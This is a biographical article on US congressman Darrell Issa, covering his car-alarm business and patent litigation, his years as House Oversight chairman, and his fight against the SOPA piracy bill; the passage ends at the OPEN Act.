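# Darrell Issa's career, from car alarms to the House subcommittee on intellectual property and AI

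## Who is Darrell Issa, and how did he make his fortune in car alarms?

Darrell Issa (born 1953) is a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from southern California, and a businessman who made his money in car alarms. He served in the House from January 2001 to January 2019 and returned in January 2021. In March 2026 he announced that he would not run again, and his term ends on 3 January 2027. From 2011 to 2015 he chaired the House Oversight Committee, which investigates the federal government. According to the Milken Institute's *Darrell Issa*, a short biography, he now chairs the House Judiciary subcommittee on courts, intellectual property, artificial intelligence and the internet (the IP subcommittee). He has chaired it once before.

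The House does most of its detailed work in committees, and the majority party supplies every chairman. A chairman largely decides which hearings the committee holds, which witnesses it calls and which bills come to a vote. A subcommittee chairman does the same for a narrower subject, though a bill passed there normally still needs the full committee's approval. The Oversight chairman has unusually broad freedom, because House rules let that committee investigate "any matter" and its chairman can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. In an interview carried by the Colorado public radio station KUNC, *Past Haunts Rep. Issa, Head Of Investigative Panel* (2011), Ryan Lizza, who profiled Issa for The New Yorker, said that Issa could subpoena anyone for any reason, and that only politics and his party's leaders would restrain him.

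Intellectual property (IP) is the other recurring subject of his career. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, today generally until twenty years after the application. In return, the inventor has to publish how it works. Copyright covers songs, films, books and software as their authors wrote or recorded them, but not the ideas in them. A trademark protects the name or logo that buyers recognize a maker's goods by, and it can last as long as the owner keeps using it. A car-alarm company depends mostly on patents and trademarks, because a competitor can buy one of its alarms and copy the sensor, or put a similar name on a cheaper product.

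### From Cleveland to Vista

Issa left high school at 17 to join the Army, which trained him in electronics for bomb disposal. He left the Army in 1980 and began working at a small electronics firm in the Cleveland area. In the company history *Directed Electronics, Inc*, Frank Uhle calls the firm A.C. Custom and says Issa founded it with his former scoutmaster. Other accounts call it Quantum Enterprises and say it assembled bug zappers and CB radio parts for other companies.

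One of its customers was a struggling car-alarm maker, Steal Stopper. Issa had lent Steal Stopper $60,000, and when its founder, Joey Adkins, missed a payment, Issa foreclosed and took the company. Adkins stayed on as an employee. Steal Stopper soon supplied Ford with thousands of alarms. In 1985 Issa sold it to a California maker of home alarms and moved to Vista, north of San Diego, to work for the buyer. He left shortly afterwards to build up Directed Electronics (DEI).

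In Uhle's slightly different account, the bankrupt customer that Issa bought in 1982 was Directed Electronics itself, and Issa moved it west in 1986 to merge it with a home-security manufacturer, but the deal fell through. The two accounts are similar, and Steal Stopper was later one of DEI's brands, so they may well describe one business under two names. The Los Angeles Times' *Issa Kicks Off Campaign to Unseat Boxer* reported that Issa, launching his 1998 Senate campaign, spoke of turning a $7,000 investment into a fortune.

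This confusion probably explains why DEI has more than one founding date. The company, now called Directed, says it was founded in Cleveland in 1982. Trivest, the private equity firm that later bought control, announced in The Auto Channel's *Trivest Acquires Directed Electronics, Inc., Maker of the Viper Car Alarm* (1999) that Issa and his wife Kathy had established DEI in 1986. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Issa Official Biography* (2009) states that Issa founded and built the company "in the mid-1990s", which is too late for its founding. The better-supported date for the legal entity is 1982, which Uhle gives as the year of incorporation and Directed gives as the year of founding, but the business that made Issa rich dates from 1986.

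That year, DEI stopped making alarms for carmakers such as BMW and General Motors and began selling its own brands in the aftermarket, which supplies parts that owners add after buying a car. It sold mainly through car-audio shops, whose staff knew how to wire devices into a dashboard. Uhle puts annual sales at about $15 million around 1990 and at $47 million in 1992, when DEI shipped 400,000 systems, 35 percent more than the year before. DEI therefore received just under $120 a system in 1992. The alarms were priced at $200 to $600, so the shops that sold and fitted them presumably kept a good part of the price.

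Rising car theft helped DEI grow, and so did its marketing. Its flagship alarm was the Viper, and in December 1992 DEI added an option that played a spoken warning in Issa's voice: "Protected by Viper. Stand back." DEI's share of the vehicle-security market fell from 42 percent in about 1993 to 27 percent by 1996, the year it branched out into car speakers and amplifiers. Sales still reached about $90 million by 1999.

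### The shock sensor and Issa's own patents

The shock sensor, which detects a blow or jolt to the car, was the part that mattered most in court. Circuit Judge Rich (1993) described one design in *Code-Alarm, Inc. v. Electromotive Technologies Corporation*. A magnet and a wire coil sit next to each other, one fixed and the other hung so that it can move. When someone hits or rocks the car, the hanging part moves and induces a voltage in the coil, which sets off the alarm. The patent examiner had allowed the claim because the hanging part could move in several planes, so the sensor worked in any position and was easier to install.

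A sensor that can only trigger the full siren is a nuisance, because a careless pedestrian sets it off as easily as a thief. Issa worked on that problem himself. He and four co-inventors received a patent in 1996, Google Patents' *Advanced automotive automation and security system*, for an alarm that sorts its inputs into four levels:

- A light disturbance never produces more than a few seconds of chirps or a recorded voice.
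- At the second level the first trigger gets the same mild warning, but another one within about ten seconds brings the full alarm.
- An opened door brings several seconds of warning and then the full siren, unless the owner disarms the system.
- The fourth input sets off everything at once.

Issa's biographies credit him with 37 patents. Patent Leaderboard's *Darrell E. Issa*, a page in a US patent database, lists 35, granted between 1985 and 2001. The gap may come from how the database matches names. Of the 25 most recent, nine are design patents, which protect only a product's appearance, and most of these are for remote controls and alarm housings. The other 16 cover how something works, and 13 of those list Jerry Birchfield as a co-inventor. Several concern "code hopping", in which the remote control changes its signal with each use so that a thief cannot record it and play it back.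 Issa is the sole inventor on three of the 16, including one for a spare cellphone charging unit. He was therefore a working inventor in his field, usually as part of a team.

### Code-Alarm

The magnet-and-coil patent, though, originally belonged to a company called Electromotive Technologies. Code-Alarm, a Michigan competitor, sued in November 1987 to have it declared invalid or not infringed. DEI later acquired an interest in the patent and became a party to the case, according to Code-Alarm's annual report for 1996 (*Form 10-K*).

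The dispute was over whether the magnet in Code-Alarm's sensor was "moveable rotatably", as the patent claim required. The magnet turned by one or two degrees at most, and the trial judge held that this was not rotation. Rich and two colleagues reversed his ruling in September 1993 because the claim set no minimum amount of rotation, and sent the case back for a decision on damages.

In June 1995 the trial court entered judgment for $5.6 million, or about $5.9 million with interest. Code-Alarm had meanwhile moved on to two later sensor designs, but DEI pursued those as well, and the court tentatively held that they also infringed. By early 1998 Code-Alarm faced posting a bond of about $8.7 million to appeal. On 19 June 1998 it paid DEI $10 million to end all litigation between them. DEI announced the settlement in The Auto Channel's *DEI Settles for $10 Million from Industry Competitor* (1998).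 Issa called the sum "far less than we were owed" but thought it was worth accepting less to get back to the core business.

DEI put its total winnings at more than $16 million, including $6 million that Code-Alarm had already paid. Uhle reports another $2 million from a second suit over a similar violation, which would bring the total close to $18 million. The figures DEI published on the day seem to account for its total without that payment, so $16 million is the safer figure. Before legal costs, that is more than a sixth of DEI's 1999 sales.

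The case nearly put Code-Alarm's survival in question. In March 1996 the company had a litigation reserve of $5.8 million and shareholders' equity of only $8.6 million, according to Code-Alarm's *Form 10-Q* (1996). The following year it brought in an investor, Pegasus. Under the terms in Code-Alarm's *Form 8-K* (1997), Pegasus could finance up to $12 million of a judgment, bond or settlement in the shock-sensor case, and each million would entitle it to another 2 percent of the company.

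Code-Alarm had patents of its own. In August 1993 it got the International Trade Commission (ITC), the US agency that hears complaints about imports that infringe IP, to investigate DEI and three other companies. Code-Alarm's patent covered an alarm receiver that can learn the code of a new remote control. One of the four, Audiovox, took a license. DEI argued that the patent was invalid under the "on-sale bar", which denies a patent to an inventor who waits more than a year after the first sale to apply. Code-Alarm had applied in November 1988. DEI produced evidence that another firm, Clifford Electronics, had been selling an alarm with every claimed feature before November 1987.

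Six days before the trial, Code-Alarm tried to withdraw its complaint. The judge refused and ruled the patent invalid. The U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC) let that ruling stand, as it explained in *In the Matter of Certain Vehicle Security Systems and Components Thereof* (1994), and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit affirmed it in *Code Alarm, Inc. v. United States International Trade Commission* (1995). In 1995, Code-Alarm filed an ITC complaint over a second patent, on a device that stops the car from starting, and then dropped it. In the spring of 1998, Uhle writes, a court rejected both its infringement claim and the patent itself.

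Before he entered Congress, Issa had collected millions on a patent that his company had bought into, and had paid lawyers to invalidate patents that should not have existed. He had also dealt with the ITC as a defendant, years before he proposed giving the agency a role against piracy websites.

### Viper against Viper

DEI's best-known trademark fight was with Chrysler, which it sued in early 1992 after the carmaker brought out a sports car called the Dodge Viper. By Uhle's account, the only detailed one, DEI acted when it learned that Chrysler was planning to promote the car with branded merchandise. DEI already sold clothing, watches and coffee mugs under the Viper name. The two companies settled in December 1992, and Chrysler licensed the name for a sum that neither disclosed.

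On 7 July 2000, with Issa still in charge, DEI filed two more patent suits in California. According to RPX's database of patent suits, *Directed Electronics v. Brian Jong Sil Pak* involved the old magnet-and-coil claim. The claims in *Directed Electronics v. Zeb Audio, et al* covered ways of indicating how serious a shock is, and their wording matches the titles of patents that Issa holds with Birchfield. A year later, a DEI manager told the trade magazine TWICE that the company had close to 80 patents in automotive security. Some had come from Clifford, which DEI bought in July 2000 and whose early sales had sunk Code-Alarm's patent.

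### Selling the company

By then Issa was chairman of the Consumer Electronics Association, a trade group of about 2,000 companies that runs the annual Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. Uhle writes that Inc. magazine named him its Entrepreneur of the Year in 1994, and the House Oversight Committee also gave the title without mentioning a region, but the Milken Institute says the award was "for the San Diego region". The regional version is more likely to be right, because the House Oversight Committee listed The San Diego Union Tribune among those giving the award, and a local newspaper would be unlikely to pick a national winner.

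Trivest announced its purchase of DEI on 28 December 1999. According to Uhle, it paid about $160 million for 80 percent of the company, which values the whole at roughly $200 million, a little over twice its annual sales. The announcement rules out the date Directed gives for the sale, the end of 2000. Directed probably confused the sale with Issa's departure, since he stayed on as chief executive until he won his House seat in November 2000.

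Uhle writes that one reason Issa sold was to reduce the appearance of a conflict of interest. But he still held shares in DEI and was among the selling shareholders when it went public in December 2005, almost five years into his time in Congress. During his Oversight chairmanship, KUNC's *House Investigator Issa Has Faced Allegations As Well* described him as the wealthiest member of Congress, worth as much as $450 million.

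### The early allegations

Reporters have examined Issa's early years since he ran for the Senate in 1998. Police arrested him over stolen cars in 1972 and 1980, and prosecutors dropped both cases. Issa says the 1972 arrest, over a Maserati, was a case of mistaken identity. A third accusation, from his time in the Army, led to no discipline, according to Roll Call's *Issa’s Past Is Bared as He Pushes Cal. Recall*. He has denied involvement in car theft, though when a CNBC interviewer asked in 2003 whether he had ever stolen a car, he replied, "The truth is a relative term." Also in 1972, police found a handgun in his glove compartment. He pleaded guilty to possessing an unregistered firearm (KUNC says carrying a concealed weapon) and received probation and a small fine. He has said he believes the record has since been expunged. The most serious allegation concerns the fire that destroyed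 his Cleveland-area factory in September 1982. Adkins, the founder of Steal Stopper, accused him of preparing for it. Less than three weeks earlier, Issa had raised the fire insurance from $100,000 to more than $400,000, and a co-worker said he had taken the company's computer and financial files out of the building. The insurer concluded that the fire was arson and refused to pay the claim, then settled with him out of court. The state fire marshal never determined a cause, and prosecutors brought no charges. Issa says he had nothing to do with the fire, and told Lizza that "you can always build a circumstantial case."

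## How did he reach Congress, and what did he do as Oversight chairman?

Issa entered politics as a trade-association leader and a large donor to California Republicans. In 1996 he helped lead the campaign for Proposition 209, which barred the state's public institutions from considering race or sex in hiring, contracting and admissions. Two years later he ran for office himself, seeking the Republican nomination to challenge Democratic Senator Barbara Boxer.

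He ran to the right of his party's leaders. The Los Angeles Times reported that at his campaign launch he called for abolishing the Internal Revenue Service and for removing Saddam Hussein, with ground troops if necessary. He also complained that Republicans in Congress had agreed to spend more than President Clinton had asked for. By the end of 1997 he had spent $2.7 million, against about $750,000 for his main rival, the state treasurer Matt Fong. In all, he put about $10 million of his car-alarm fortune into the race and raised only $400,000 from others. Fong, who raised $3 million, beat him 45 percent to 40. California's primary was then open to voters of any party, and a San Francisco exit poll suggested that many Asian Americans who normally voted Democratic had crossed over to support Fong.

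The money did make Issa's name known around San Diego. When Ron Packard, the Republican congressman for the area north of the city, decided to retire in 2000, Issa led the primary with 35 percent of the vote to state senator Bill Morrow's 24. The district was safely Republican, and in November he beat the Democrat, Peter Kouvelis, 61 percent to 28. He was still chairman of the Consumer Electronics Association, whose president, Gary Shapiro, said the election "gives our industry another friend in the Congress", according to the San Diego Reader's *Lobbyist in the house*.

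### The recall of Gray Davis

Few people outside his district had heard of Issa until 2003, when he paid for much of the drive to remove California's Democratic governor, Gray Davis. Davis had won re-election the previous November, but the state faced a $38 billion budget deficit. Under California law, enough signatures on a petition force a recall election, in which voters decide whether to remove the governor and choose a replacement, who needs only more votes than any other candidate.

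The drive was failing until Issa began paying for it that spring, and it probably would not have reached the ballot that year without him. He gave more than $1.6 million, or more than $1.7 million according to a 2010 profile by the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom. Roll Call reported that organizers needed about 900,000 signatures and had more than 1.5 million by early July.

Issa wanted to be governor, and a crowded field might have helped him, since as a conservative he could not expect a majority. But in one poll only 6 percent of Californians recognized his name, and Davis's allies were publicizing Issa's old arrests. A spokesman for the anti-recall campaign said it made sense to target Issa "because he is the one writing the checks". When Arnold Schwarzenegger entered the race two days before the filing deadline, Issa dropped out. He later worried that Schwarzenegger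 and another Republican, Tom McClintock, would split the vote, and suggested voting against the recall unless one of them withdrew. He eventually endorsed Schwarzenegger, who won in October.

### Taking over the Oversight Committee

In January 2009 Issa became the Oversight Committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Republicans won the House in November 2010, and he took over as chairman two months later.

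Issa gave conflicting accounts of what he would do as chairman. In a USA Today op-ed, *How Oversight Should Work* (2010), he wrote that oversight should not be "a political weapon against the occupant of the Oval Office". That same month he told the radio host Rush Limbaugh that Obama was "one of the most corrupt presidents in modern times", though he later said he had not meant that Obama was personally corrupt. He told Politico that he wanted "seven hearings a week, times 40 weeks", or 280 a year. Howard Kurtz (2010), in The Daily Beast's *Darrell Issa*, reported that Issa's staff of investigators would grow from 40 to 80.

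Issa first planned six major investigations in three months. The subjects included WikiLeaks, recalls at the Food and Drug Administration, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's failure to explain the 2008 crash. Barr (2011), in *Issa vs. the FCIC, round 2*, pointed out that the commission, which Issa had helped to create, had not yet published its report.

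Issa could issue subpoenas without a committee vote. Some earlier chairmen had sought the ranking member's agreement first, and Elijah Cummings of Maryland, the senior Democrat, asked Issa to do the same, but he would not commit to it. By the Democrats' count, he issued about a hundred subpoenas on his own authority in four years. Before the election he had said he would not make "corporate America live in fear" of subpoenas, and his best-known ones went to the government. The committee's broad jurisdiction also let him plan a hearing on SOPA, an online piracy bill that belonged to another committee.

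As Oversight chairman, Issa twice ran into a weakness in how the House enforces subpoenas. When a witness defies a subpoena, the House can vote to hold that person in contempt of Congress. It then refers the case to the US attorney in Washington. Because the US attorney works for the Justice Department, an administration can decline to prosecute its own officials, which leaves the House to sue in civil court.

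### Fast and Furious

Operation Fast and Furious was a gun-trafficking investigation by the Phoenix office of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department. From late 2009, agents watched suspected "straw buyers" (people who buy guns for someone else) acquire about 2,000 firearms. They let most of the guns go, hoping to trace them to the leaders of Mexican drug cartels, but lost track of the guns. In December 2010 a gunman killed a Border Patrol agent, Brian Terry, in Arizona, and investigators found two rifles from the operation at the scene.

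Issa and Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, accused the Justice Department of letting buyers leave with the guns and then misleading Congress about it. Several ATF agents, including John Dodson, testified that their superiors had told them not to stop the buyers. The department had told Grassley in a letter of 4 February 2011 that ATF did not let guns go this way, but it withdrew the letter as inaccurate that December.

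By then the dispute was mostly about documents. The department had handed over some 7,600 pages but withheld most of its internal discussions from after the February letter, which might have shown when officials learned that the letter was false. On 20 June 2012 Obama claimed executive privilege over them, a president's right to keep some internal deliberations confidential. The committee voted 23 to 17 the same day to recommend holding Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt. Eight days later the full House agreed by 255 to 67. Seventeen Democrats voted in favor, while more than a hundred others walked out or refused to vote. The House had never before held a sitting Cabinet member in contempt. It also voted 258 to 95 to authorize a civil suit.

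The Justice Department declined to prosecute Holder. In September 2012 its inspector general, an independent internal watchdog, faulted 14 officials but found no evidence that Holder had known of the tactics before early 2011. The lawsuit outlasted Issa's chairmanship. In January 2016 a federal judge rejected the privilege claim, largely because the department had already made much of the information public, and the department released the disputed records that April. Issa was right that the department had given Congress false information, and the House eventually got most of what he had asked for, but the evidence never showed that Holder had approved the operation.

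### The IRS and Lois Lerner

Groups that want certain kinds of tax exemption must show the IRS that politics is not their main activity. In May 2013, after an audit, the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters reported that IRS staff had chosen applications for extra scrutiny based on names such as "Tea Party" and "Patriots". Some of these groups waited years for an answer. Issa's staff were among those who had pressed for the audit.

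Lois Lerner ran the division that handled the applications. On 22 May 2013, she read the committee a statement saying that she had done nothing wrong, then refused to answer questions, citing her Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate herself. Republicans argued that she had given up that right by asserting her innocence, and the committee voted 22 to 17 that she had. Issa recalled her in March 2014, and she refused again. He ended the hearing and had Cummings's microphone cut off while Cummings was trying to speak, for which he later apologized.

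The House held Lerner in contempt on 7 May 2014 by 231 to 187, with six Democrats in favor. Her emails showed hostility to conservatives, but many were missing, and the IRS said her hard drive had crashed in 2011. Issa had suggested that Washington was directing the targeting. Cummings responded by releasing an interview with an IRS manager in Cincinnati, a self-described conservative Republican, who knew of no White House involvement.

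In March 2015 the US attorney declined to prosecute Lerner for contempt, concluding that she had not given up her Fifth Amendment right. That October the Justice Department closed its wider investigation without charges. It found mismanagement and poor judgment, but no evidence of political motives that would support a prosecution. In 2017 the inspector general reported that the IRS had also used words such as "Progressive" and "Occupy" to select groups. These findings show that the scrutiny was improper, but they do not establish a White House plot against conservatives.

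### Benghazi

On 11 September 2012 militants attacked the American diplomatic compound in Benghazi, Libya, and then a nearby CIA base. They killed Ambassador Christopher Stevens and three other Americans. Republicans accused the State Department of having refused requests for more security, and the White House of blaming a protest over an anti-Islam video, weeks before an election, when it knew that terrorists were responsible.

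Issa held hearings on the September 2012 attack in Benghazi, Libya, that killed Ambassador Christopher Stevens. In October 2012 Eric Nordstrom, who had been in charge of security for the American diplomats in Libya, testified that Washington had resisted his requests for more security. In May 2013 Gregory Hicks, Stevens's deputy, testified that he had thought from the start that it was a terrorist attack. Issa went further than his evidence at a fundraiser in February 2014, when he said he suspected that Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had told the defense secretary to "stand down", meaning not to send help. Other congressional investigators, including Republicans, found no such order.

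Issa lost the Benghazi investigation in the spring of 2014. Judicial Watch, a conservative group, had sued for records and obtained an email in which a White House aide, Ben Rhodes, set out how officials should discuss the protests and the video on television. Issa had subpoenaed documents of this kind but had never received the email. Five House committees had been investigating separately, and Speaker John Boehner concluded that a single select committee, a temporary panel with one subject, needed to replace them. On 2 May, the day Boehner announced the panel, Issa subpoenaed Secretary of State John Kerry. Six days later the House voted 232 to 186 to create the panel, which did not include Issa. Boehner chose Trey Gowdy of South Carolina to lead it.

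There was no contempt vote over Benghazi. In its 2016 report, Gowdy's committee criticized the security and the military's slow response but found no new evidence of wrongdoing by Clinton in the attack. Its requests for her correspondence helped reveal her use of a private email server.

### Spending data

While Issa was fighting the administration over documents, he also worked with Cummings on bills to make government records easier to use. The Digital Accountability and Transparency Act (DATA Act) was the most ambitious. The government's website USASpending.gov already listed grants and contracts, but agencies described their spending in incompatible ways, and readers could not trace money from the budget account to the company that received it.

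Issa introduced the first version of the DATA Act in 2011, and it passed the House but not the Senate. His second, H.R. 2061, passed the House by 388 to 1 in November 2013. The version that became law was S. 994, a companion bill from Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, though H.R. 2061 is sometimes described as the bill Obama signed. E Pluribus Unum's *U.S. House passes historic open government bill*, an account by a technology journalist, credits Issa with originating the legislation and his former aide Hudson Hollister with helping to draft the 2011 version. The Senate passed S. 994 on 10 April 2014, the House followed on 28 April, and Obama signed it on 9 May.

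The two bills had the same core but differed in several ways:

| | Issa's H.R. 2061 | S. 994, the law |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the data standards | Treasury, in consultation with the White House budget office and others | Treasury and the budget office together |
| Searching the data for fraud | The board that tracked the 2009 stimulus would do this for all spending | Treasury may set up a data center |
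| Trial of simpler reporting by recipients | Three years, run by the board | Two years, run by the budget office |
| Agency travel | Capped at 70 percent of 2010 spending through 2018 | No cap |
| Estimated cost, 2014 to 2018 | $395 million | $300 million |

Hollister thought the loss of the fraud-tracking system was serious because agencies would have little reason to correct their mistakes if nobody inside the government used the data. The final law does require inspectors general to check samples of the data. The Senate bill lacked that safeguard when the House voted, according to Nextgov's *House passes DATA Act* (2013).

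The loss of the travel rules was easier to defend. Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, objected in the Congressional Record's *Digital Accountability and Transparency Act of 2013* (2013) that an agency would have to file a report for sending one employee to a conference that cost more than $10,000 in total, even if the employee's only expense was a $30 train ticket.

The law requires agencies to publish their spending by account and program at least every quarter, in a common format that anyone can download in bulk. They began reporting this way in 2017.

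### Buying computers

Issa wrote the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA) with Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat. The government was spending more than $80 billion a year on information technology, nearly half of it on keeping old systems running. Connolly counted more than 250 chief information officers across the agencies, none with enough authority to manage the spending.

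The House passed Issa's Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act by voice vote in February 2014. Congress then put a revised version into the annual defense bill, which Obama signed that December. It gave the chief information officers of the major civilian agencies a say over technology budgets and contracts, and required agencies to publish the cost, schedule and risk of big projects. It also pushed them to close surplus data centers and buy software licenses jointly. Issa's original bill required the president to appoint or designate the chief information officers at 16 agencies, but the final version dropped that requirement. The Oversight Committee has continued to use the law since Issa gave up the chair, grading agencies on their compliance since 2015.

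### Freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone request federal records, with nine exemptions. Issa's H.R. 1211 would have made agencies release a record unless they could foresee harm from doing so, created one website for all requests, and made improper withholding grounds for discipline. The House passed it 410 to 0 in February 2014.

The Senate passed its own version unanimously that December, including a 25-year limit on how long agencies could withhold internal deliberations. The bill needed one more House vote, which never took place. Collins (2014), in *Push to Reform the Freedom of Information Act Collapses in House*, reported that Boehner had shelved the bill and then said he had "no knowledge" of the plan for it. Issa spread the blame more widely, saying in the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Issa* (2014) that the House had run out of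 time to address concerns about the Senate bill, and that the Senate could still pass his. That was true, but a House vote on the Senate bill would have been quicker, and Boehner, the speaker from Issa's own party, controlled the House schedule.

The administration had also been lobbying against the reform. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2016) sued for the records and obtained a Justice Department memo objecting to almost every part of the House bill, although much of the bill copied the department's own policies word for word.

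Cummings and Issa tried again in the next Congress. As with the DATA Act, the Senate's version became law, on 30 June 2016. It included the presumption of openness, the single website and the 25-year limit. Government Executive's *Obama Signs FOIA Reform and Announces New Transparency Steps* (2016) noted that Issa went out of his way to thank Cummings.

### Critics and admirers

The hearing that most damaged Issa's reputation took place on 16 February 2012 and examined a rule requiring employers' health insurance to cover birth control. The witnesses on the first panel were all men. Democrats had asked to call Sandra Fluke, a Georgetown law student, but Issa refused, saying that they had submitted her name too late and that the hearing concerned religious freedom, not contraception. Democrats disputed that they had missed the deadline, and several walked out. Two women testified on a later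 panel, but the photograph of the all-male panel circulated nationwide.

In 2011 a liberal group, American Family Voices, filed an ethics complaint over Issa's business interests, alleging that he had used his position to help Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and the parent company of DEI. His office rejected the allegations.

Obama criticized Issa in October 2016, after Issa sent voters a mailer with a photograph of the president signing a bill that Issa had co-sponsored. Obama said Issa's main contribution had been to obstruct and to waste money on "trumped up investigations that have led nowhere". Issa replied that he had worked with the administration on good legislation and "called out wrongdoing wherever I saw it". Obama's description does not fit Fast and Furious, where his own Justice Department had to retract what it told Congress. It is more accurate for the larger accusations against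 Holder, Clinton and the White House, which Issa never proved.

The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gave Issa its Good Government Award in 2010, partly for publicizing New York Federal Reserve records on the bailout of the insurer AIG. He was still in the minority then, so the award was not for his work as chairman. The group's *Game-Changing DATA Act Clears the House* later praised that work, and the group thanked him again in 2016 for the FOIA reform. Warner, the Democrat whose version of the DATA Act became law, thanked both Issa and Cummings when the House passed theirs.

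## What did he fight for on internet piracy, copyright and patents before 2015?

While he ran the Oversight Committee, Issa also sat on the House Judiciary Committee, which writes patent and copyright law. His best-known fight there was against the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), H.R. 3261, which the committee's Republican chairman, Lamar Smith of Texas, introduced on 26 October 2011 with twelve cosponsors from both parties. The bill's supporters included the film studios' trade association, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions.

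Smith wanted to reach piracy sites based abroad. American agents could already seize domain names (web addresses such as example.com) registered in the United States, but not those registered abroad. They seized 350 between June 2010 and November 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting*. Smith put the losses from piracy at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, though government auditors had cautioned that nobody could precisely measure the cost to the whole economy.

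### How SOPA would have worked

Under the original text of the U.S. Congress' *Stop Online Piracy Act* (2011), the attorney general would first sue a site's owner or the holder of its domain name. If neither had an American address, the suit could name the site itself as the defendant and go ahead with nobody there to defend it. The government would have to show that the site did business with Americans and that its operator was committing or "facilitating" criminal piracy or counterfeiting.

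A judge could then order the site to stop. A foreign pirate would probably ignore the order, so what mattered was the next step. With the court's approval, the attorney general could serve copies on four kinds of American company, which normally had five days to act:

- Internet providers had to keep their subscribers from reaching the site, including by blocking its domain name.
- Search engines had to remove direct links to it.
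- Payment networks had to stop payments to it from American customers.
- Advertising services had to stop doing business with it.

Rights holders had a quicker route that needed no judge. A studio could notify payment and advertising firms that a site was "dedicated to theft of U.S. property", and the firms had five days to cut it off unless its operator sent a counter-notice. This part covered American sites too. Three days before the committee took up the bill, Smith released a rewrite that dropped the notices, applied only to foreign sites, and required rights holders to go to court first.

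### Why engineers and internet companies objected

A browser finds a website through the domain name system (DNS). It sends the site's name to a server, usually one run by the user's internet provider, and the server returns a numerical address. Under SOPA, the provider's server would have withheld the address of a blocked site. The site would have stayed online, and users could still have reached it by typing its numerical address or using a DNS server in another country.

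The more serious objection was about security. Criminals also tamper with DNS answers, for example to send a bank's customers to a fake site. Engineers had spent years developing DNSSEC, which adds a digital signature to each answer so that a browser can recognize a forgery. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, explained in a letter to the committee that a browser that gets no signed answer should keep trying other servers until it finds one. This protects the user from hijackers, but it also bypasses court-ordered blocks, because the browser cannot distinguish them from criminal tampering. SOPA would also have let the attorney general sue anyone who knowingly offered a product designed to bypass a block, so browser makers had reason to worry about adding this feature.

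According to infojustice, committee members cited warnings that included a letter from 83 internet engineers and another from Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols.

Internet companies also worried about being sued. Under the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a company that hosts its users' uploads is generally not liable for their piracy if it removes material promptly when the copyright owner complains. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, argued in its paper *The Stop Online Piracy Act* that the bill would create "major new litigation risks" for companies that relied on this protection.

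### The committee debate

The Judiciary Committee began amending the bill on 15 December 2011. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, made the clerk read Smith's whole rewrite aloud, and Issa joined her in asking for a delay. The committee had held one hearing, at which only one witness opposed the bill, and Issa wanted another with technical experts.

Issa's main amendment, offered with Lofgren, would have removed the bill's blocking of domain names and search results but kept its measures against payments and advertising. In the transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Markup of H.R. 3261, Stop Online Piracy Act* (2011), he drew on his years in car alarms to argue that thieves "will begin working the very next day around what you have." He also predicted that Americans would move from Google to a foreign search engine that ignored American law. Without the blocking, he told Smith,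 the bill would be "a fraction as controversial".

Smith replied that sites like The Pirate Bay, which he ranked as the 89th most visited in the United States, were too well known to depend on search engines, so the bill had to block their domain names. Mel Watt, a North Carolina Democrat, added that people still use locks even though burglars can pick them. Jason Chaffetz, a Utah Republican, answered that, according to the experts, this bill would remove a lock. Chaffetz had the stronger argument. Ineffective blocking would do little harm, but if it held back DNSSEC, it would weaken security for people who had never visited a pirate site. Smith's rewrite of the bill barred courts from requiring anything that impaired the security of the domain name system, but it left judges to decide what that ruled out.

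The committee rejected the amendment by 22 votes to 12. It also rejected three more from Issa, 24 to 6, 24 to 10 and on a voice vote, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 3261, the "Stop Online Piracy Act"* (2011). The ACLU, which opposed the bill, reported that members got through only about half of the 55 amendments in two days. The second day ended abruptly after Chaffetz again asked for hearings with experts. Smith scheduled a third session for 21 December but postponed it, and the committee never finished the markup.

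### The hearing that did not happen

As Oversight chairman, Issa could call the experts himself, and on 9 January 2012 he scheduled a hearing on DNS and search-engine blocking for 18 January. The House Oversight Committee's *Issa Announces Oversight Hearing on DNS & Search Engine Blocking* (2012) lists seven witnesses, including a computer scientist from Sandia National Laboratories, Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, and Baker. None came from the film or music business, so the hearing would probably have been as one-sided as the one Issa had complained about.

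Smith then announced that he would remove domain-name blocking, and the House majority leader, Eric Cantor, assured Issa that no anti-piracy bill would reach the floor without a consensus. Issa postponed the hearing on 14 January. In the House Oversight Committee's *Issa* (2012), he still called SOPA "fundamentally flawed". Smith had not offered to drop the search-engine rules, which Issa's amendment had also asked for, and the Senate was about to vote on a similar bill, the Protect IP Act (PIPA).

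On 18 January Wikipedia closed its English edition for a day, Google covered its logo with a black bar, and thousands of smaller sites went offline. Issa applauded the protest, saying in the House Oversight Committee's *Issa Statement on #SOPA & #PIPA Website Blackouts* (2012) that it had beaten back "a backroom lobbying effort" by groups used to getting their way. On 20 January the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, postponed the vote on PIPA, and Smith put SOPA aside.

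The blackout did more to stop the two bills than anything Issa did in committee, where he lost every vote on his own amendments. But Cantor gave his assurance four days before the blackout, and the White House came out against DNS blocking on the day Issa announced the assurance. Issa and the other Republican opponents had probably already made a quick House vote unlikely.

### The OPEN Act

Issa and Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed an alternative, the Online Protection and Enforcement of Digital Trade Act (OPEN Act). Wyden introduced it in the Senate on 17 December 2011, and Issa introduced the House version, H.R. 3782, on the day of the blackout. The bill would have treated pirated films and music from abroad as a kind of infringing import and sent complaints to the International Trade Commission (ITC), where DEI had once been a defendant.

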